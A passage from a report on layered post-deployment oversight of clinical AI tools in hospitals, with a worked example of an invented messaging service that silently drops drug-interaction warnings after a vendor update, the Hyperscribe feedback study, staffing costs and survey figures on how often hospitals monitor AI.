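| A measure crosses its threshold | On-call staff if it is urgent, otherwise the huddle | At once, or the next morning |
| Two safety events of the same kind occur within 30 days | A triggered review, with a note in the committee's papers | The same day |
| An action misses its second date | The committee's chair | The next morning |
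| A restriction has lasted 14 days | The full committee | Its next meeting |
| An action is overdue at two committee meetings in a row | The provider's board | Within a week |
| A serious fault returns after the committee has closed it | The board, which can order a triggered audit | Within a week |

The time limits are illustrative. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the oversight body decide before launch what to measure, when to review it and how incidents will be reported. It suggests criteria such as worse calibration, more false positives, clinically important missed cases and harmful actions that followed from the output. Choosing these limits in advance keeps people from adjusting them to suit results they have already seen.

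Some rules can take effect without a meeting. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which a breach triggers revalidation in silent mode, where the model runs but clinicians don't see its output. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the platform's rule is to roll back. Clinicians give feedback in a fixed format that records whether they agree, the correct label, why they are unsure, whether the image was poor and what they did next. Software can count these reports, which makes similar ones much easier to notice.

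Decisions also have to travel down, or the committee will know about hazards that the daily readers have never heard of:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Committee | Technical owner, in the monitoring software |
| New sampling rule | Committee | Daily readers |
| New test case | The people who investigated the fault | Technical owner, in the nightly questions |
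| Restriction | On-call staff, huddle or committee | Clinicians and patient support |

As with repairs, the safety lead closes these items only after a test. To test a new threshold, the technical owner can replay old data that should set off the alarm.

Lessons from one service can also help the next. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* describes how an English hospital trust turned recurring problems from its AI deployments, mainly of a fracture-detection tool, into a checklist to complete before launch. Staff have since used it for chest and lung imaging projects. The trust sees this reuse as a sign that the checklist is practical, but doesn't claim that it has been independently validated.

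### One fault, day by day

Suppose the vendor updates the invented service's model at midnight on a Monday without changing the version number. About 40 messages a day need a warning about a drug interaction. The new version omits the warning from two of those 40, which is one in 1,000 of all the day's messages.

The automatic filter flags a third of these omissions, close to the best result in Fox and colleagues' test. Readers open 40 of the 100 flagged messages and ten random ones each day, and notice half of the omissions they read. On those assumptions, they will find the fault after about a week on average. This is one way it could go:

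| Day | What happens | Exposures so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The update goes live. Uptime, message volume and guardrail counts look normal | 2 |
| 2 | Seven of the 200 nightly answers have changed marks, below the limit of about ten. Both questions about drug interactions pass | 4 |
| 4 | A reader opens a reply to a woman who takes spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium. She had asked about a salt substitute made of potassium chloride. The reply has no warning, but it reads well and the reader passes it | 8 |
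| 8 | Another reader notices a missing warning in a different reply | 16 |
| 9 | The huddle opens a triggered review at 8:30. By noon, pharmacists are answering all messages that call for an interaction warning | 17 |
| 17 | The vendor has missed its second date for a repair, so the item goes to the committee's chair, who phones the vendor | 17 |
| 23 | The committee reviews the restriction and changes the tests and the reading | 17 |
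| 24 | The vendor delivers the repair | 17 |
| 32 | Staff have checked 300 unsent drafts without finding the fault, and the restriction ends | 17 |

Continuous monitoring missed the fault. The override rate covers only treatment recommendations, so the fault could not have changed it. The filter flagged some of the faulty messages, but this added less than one flag a day to the usual 100, too few to notice. The nightly test included two questions about interactions, and with one warning in 20 missing, both would pass on about 90% of nights.

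The daily layer missed the fault once before catching it. On day 9, two clinicians read 120 replies that needed a warning, all drafted since the update. Six lacked the warning, compared with none of 120 from the week before the update. That difference was enough to justify a restriction. The service kept drafting replies to these messages in silent mode, so staff could later check the repair without exposing anyone to the fault. The count stays at 17 only if the hospital's prescribing software identifies every message that needs a pharmacist.

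The committee then sees that this is the second fault in a few months that began with an unannounced change. It adds 50 interaction questions to the nightly test and requires any failure among them to go to the huddle. If the same fault returned, at least one of the 50 would fail on 92% of nights. The committee also has readers choose ten of the 50 messages they review each day from those that call for an interaction warning, and it asks the vendor to announce every update, however small.

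Months later, the annual auditors plant the same omission in the test copy, and the nightly questions detect it the next morning. The auditors also leave out a warning about kidney disease, and nobody notices. The committee had fixed the hazard it knew about, but the readers are still generally poor at spotting omissions.

### The same fault without the daily layer

Now suppose the provider has no huddle and no daily readers. Monitoring still misses the update, so the fault can be discovered only if somebody complains. If one omission in 50 leads a patient or pharmacist to call, the first call comes after 25 days on average.

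In this run the first complaint comes on day 20. The committee sees it on day 23 and files it as a one-off. A second complaint comes on day 41, and at the meeting on day 53 someone notices that the two are alike. A triggered review confirms the fault, and the restriction starts at the end of day 55.

| | With the daily layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First recognized | Day 8, by a reader | Day 53, by the committee |
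| Restriction starts | Day 9 | Day 55 |
| Exposures | 17 | 110 |
| Past replies to check | 340 (17 hours) | 2,200 (110 hours) |

The gap depends on how well the filter detects omissions. If it couldn't detect them at all, readers would come across one only in their random messages, about once in 100 days, and would miss half of those. A complaint would probably be the first sign for both providers, after about 50 exposures. The huddle would hear of it the next morning, and a monthly committee two weeks later on average, after another 30 exposures. The daily layer is therefore worth having even when its readers find nothing, provided the huddle takes a single complaint seriously.

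### Hyperscribe

The traced fault is invented, but *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a real feedback loop. Canvas Medical, an electronic health records company, runs an AI scribe called Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a consultation into structured entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Clinicians can comment while they use it. Engineers investigate the comments, change the system and test the new version on a fixed set of cases before releasing it.

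Between September and December 2025, clinicians sent 107 comments. In one, a clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as those of the patient, his daughter, who had described them. Because Hyperscribe saves its work at each stage, the engineers could trace the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling voices apart. After that, clinicians mentioned the problem in only two more comments.

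Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are shares of comments, not error rates, so the share of error reports could fall even if users reported just as many errors. For example, 11 error reports among 14 comments in September and 11 among 37 in December would produce the same drop. Users who had given up on the scribe would also have stopped commenting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and may overrepresent enthusiasts.

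The tests on fixed cases are stronger evidence, though what they support is a little awkward for the company. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. A set of criteria counted as valid only if it consistently gave the note that its author thought best a higher score than the one they thought worst. The company then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases:

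| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% |
| New instructions and guardrails | 83.9% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% |
| Detection of instructions by section of the note | 83.3% |
| New underlying models | 94.7% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% |
| Shorter instructions | 94.3% |

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that three rounds of engineering left the median unchanged and that nearly all the gain came with new models from other companies. The rise from 84% to 95% is therefore poor evidence that listening to clinicians improved the notes. The engineering may still have fixed problems that the tests couldn't detect, such as a recording that users could not stop while it was paused. The tests also showed that the company could use cheaper models without lowering the score.

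Even in the later versions, a quarter of the notes scored about 81% or less. Automatic retries can also hide errors. In the tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, but retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. Counting only unfinished notes would miss a large rise in first-attempt errors.

The paper gives data from one patient appearing in another's record, with the cause unclear, as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. Under the rules above, such a case would go to the on-call clinician immediately. The study didn't measure harm to patients. Canvas Medical paid for the study, four of the authors work for the company, and the other five helped write or organize the scoring criteria.

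### How the links fail

The simplest failure is that a finding gets lost when one layer hands it to the next. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that without structured oversight, staff may record versions inconsistently, and users' feedback may never reach people who can change the system. If each handover loses 5% of items, about 14% are lost after three handovers. Automatic due dates help because an item that nobody picks up becomes visibly overdue.

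The opposite failure is that every group discusses the same item. The traced fault could appear on the agendas of the huddle, the pharmacy meeting, the committee and a weekly call with the vendor, and each group might reasonably assume that another was looking for the affected patients. Other groups can see an item's status, but only the group that owns it should decide what happens next. If the pharmacists disagree with the decision, they raise it with the owner instead of starting a second plan.

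Staff may also loosen a threshold because they are tired of its alarms. For example, the hourly check for missing medication lists might go off every night at 2 a.m., when another team maintains the database. If an engineer raises the limit from 2% of patients to 20%, the nightly alarm stops, but the check will also miss a feed that loses one list in ten during the day. Ignoring the check between 2 and 3 a.m. would solve the problem with much less risk. The people who answer alarms know which alarms are useless, so they should be able to propose changes, but the committee should first see which of last year's real faults the new limit would have missed. A loosened limit could also expire after 90 days unless the committee renews it.

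The hardest failure to notice is that staff at each layer become less careful because another layer comes after theirs. If three successive checks each catch 70% of faults and miss faults independently, 2.7% of faults get past all three. If the staff at each check know about the other two and become less careful, so that each check catches only 50%, 12.5% get through. That is more than the 9% that would get past two checks at the original 70%.

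Automation bias weakens human checks too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations, despite 20 hours of AI training. BMJ Future Health (2026) objects to relying on clinicians as the final check because they have little time or attention to spare. A committee that hears "a clinician approves every recommendation" should therefore ask how many planted errors those clinicians catch.

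*Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests tracking the share of cases in which the clinician and the model are both wrong, and treating a rise as a form of drift. This is a good measure of whether two checks still add anything to each other, but someone has to independently establish the right answer for every case in the sample.

Records alone don't repair any of these links. Mui and colleagues warn that reviews of AI failures can describe problems without correcting them if nobody has the authority to act. The annual auditors would see from the events they trace whether this has happened.

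### Staff hours

The earlier examples allow a rough estimate of what the four layers would cost the invented service, but the hours for alarms, investigations, committee papers and the audit are guesses.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alarms | 60 alarms, one hour each | 60 |
| First reading | 50 messages a day, three minutes each | 913 |
| Second reading | 10 messages a day | 183 |
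| Huddles | Five people, for 15 minutes one morning in three and three minutes otherwise | 213 |
| Investigations | Six, at 20 hours each | 120 |
| Committee | 11 people, with an hour's meeting and an hour's reading each month | 264 |
| Committee papers | Six hours a month | 72 |
| Annual audit | One audit | 200 |
| Total | | 2,025 |

Oversight amounts to slightly more than one full-time job, or ten seconds per message. Nurses would need about 36,500 hours a year to answer the messages themselves, so oversight takes 5% to 6% as much time as the work the service replaces. The estimate leaves out on-call pay, software, drills and the time clinicians spend approving recommendations.

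Reading takes more than half the hours, so it is the obvious place to save time. If one reader checked 25 messages a day and no message got a second reading, the total would fall to about 1,400 hours. Readers would then take two weeks on average to find the traced fault, and about 14 more patients would get a reply without the warning.

The daily layer, including reading and huddles, takes about 1,300 hours a year. In the traced example, it prevents 93 exposures and saves 93 hours of checking old replies. With four such faults a year, it would take about two and a half hours for each exposure prevented, after subtracting the hours saved. If one omission in 20 injured somebody, that would be 50 hours per injury prevented, which most hospitals would probably consider worthwhile. Spending that time on a fault that only misstates clinic opening hours would be a waste.

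The estimate also leaves out the time and money needed to build tests. Hyperscribe's 20 clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, on the scoring criteria, and computing cost about $25,000. Those totals don't apply directly to the invented hospital, because Canvas Medical was building a large test set for a product, while the hospital needs enough cases to check one service. But two clinicians worked on each Hyperscribe case, and each took a median of 18 minutes. At that rate, the invented service's 200 nightly questions would take about 120 hours to prepare. After that, the test would take little time or money to run until the questions go out of date.

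Review work doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the service. At a clinic whose AI answers 20 messages a day, reading every message takes an hour, as long as answering them without the AI would. The clinic would have to read a sample, share the work with other clinics or accept that the AI saves it no time.

For large health systems, by contrast, the problem is the number of AI tools. If each of Inova's 70 or so AI features took as many hours as the invented service, overseeing them would require more than 70 full-time staff. Robbie Freeman of Mount Sinai told TechTarget that staff may have to map the workflow, design and run tests, and set up monitoring for each tool.

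Central review can fall far behind when users build their own tools. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers a system in which staff write reusable tasks for a language model that searches patients' records. They ran 752 of these tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had completed central review for use across the organization. Restrictions led people to develop tasks in personal documents that nobody oversaw, so forbidding the unreviewed tasks would not have eliminated them. The paper recommends logging everything, letting users report errors on the spot and reviewing each task in proportion to how widely people use it. That is sensible, but wide use is an incomplete guide to risk, since a task that one oncologist uses to check chemotherapy doses could do more harm than a popular one that summarizes appointments.

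### How common continuing oversight is

The best US figures come from a hospital survey reported in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% checked for bias, up from 45%.

The same paper reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored after launch, but some of the other 41.9% probably did some monitoring too. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitors most or all of its predictive AI, so one that monitors a few models would count as a "no". A hospital that looks at a chart once a year could also answer "yes". Neither paper's percentages show how often anyone looked or whether they acted on what they saw.

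Other sources suggest that the quality of evaluation and monitoring varies a great deal. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting and monitoring. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* covers interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organizations that had deployed other companies' AI, 92% had evaluated it, but for some this meant checking the workflow and for others it meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. Eleven of the 27 leaders named shortages of resources, money, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI plans.

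Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies found none with a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share with such a mechanism could be as high as 22%. A study may also omit oversight that the hospital carries out. Mayo's checks of Control Tower show that some hospitals keep monitoring AI after deployment.

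Dolin and colleagues cite the other number second-hand, that 9% of FDA-registered tools have a surveillance plan. It covers only plans, and a hospital may monitor a device whose manufacturer has none. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* reports a different 9%, the share of 390 published studies that mentioned plans for updating their models. Almost all of those models were still in research, so that figure can't confirm the one about FDA tools.

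Reports of harm don't show how much monitoring is happening either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for comparable devices without AI, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem.

There is even less research on what monitoring achieves. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. Shah and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had combined expert scoring, users' feedback, technical monitoring, cost tracking and controlled tests in one continuous system before. Theirs covers one product in one company's record system and has no comparison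 group. A fairer test would introduce the layers at different hospitals in a random order, plant the same faults at each, and compare how many patients would have been exposed to them before someone acted.
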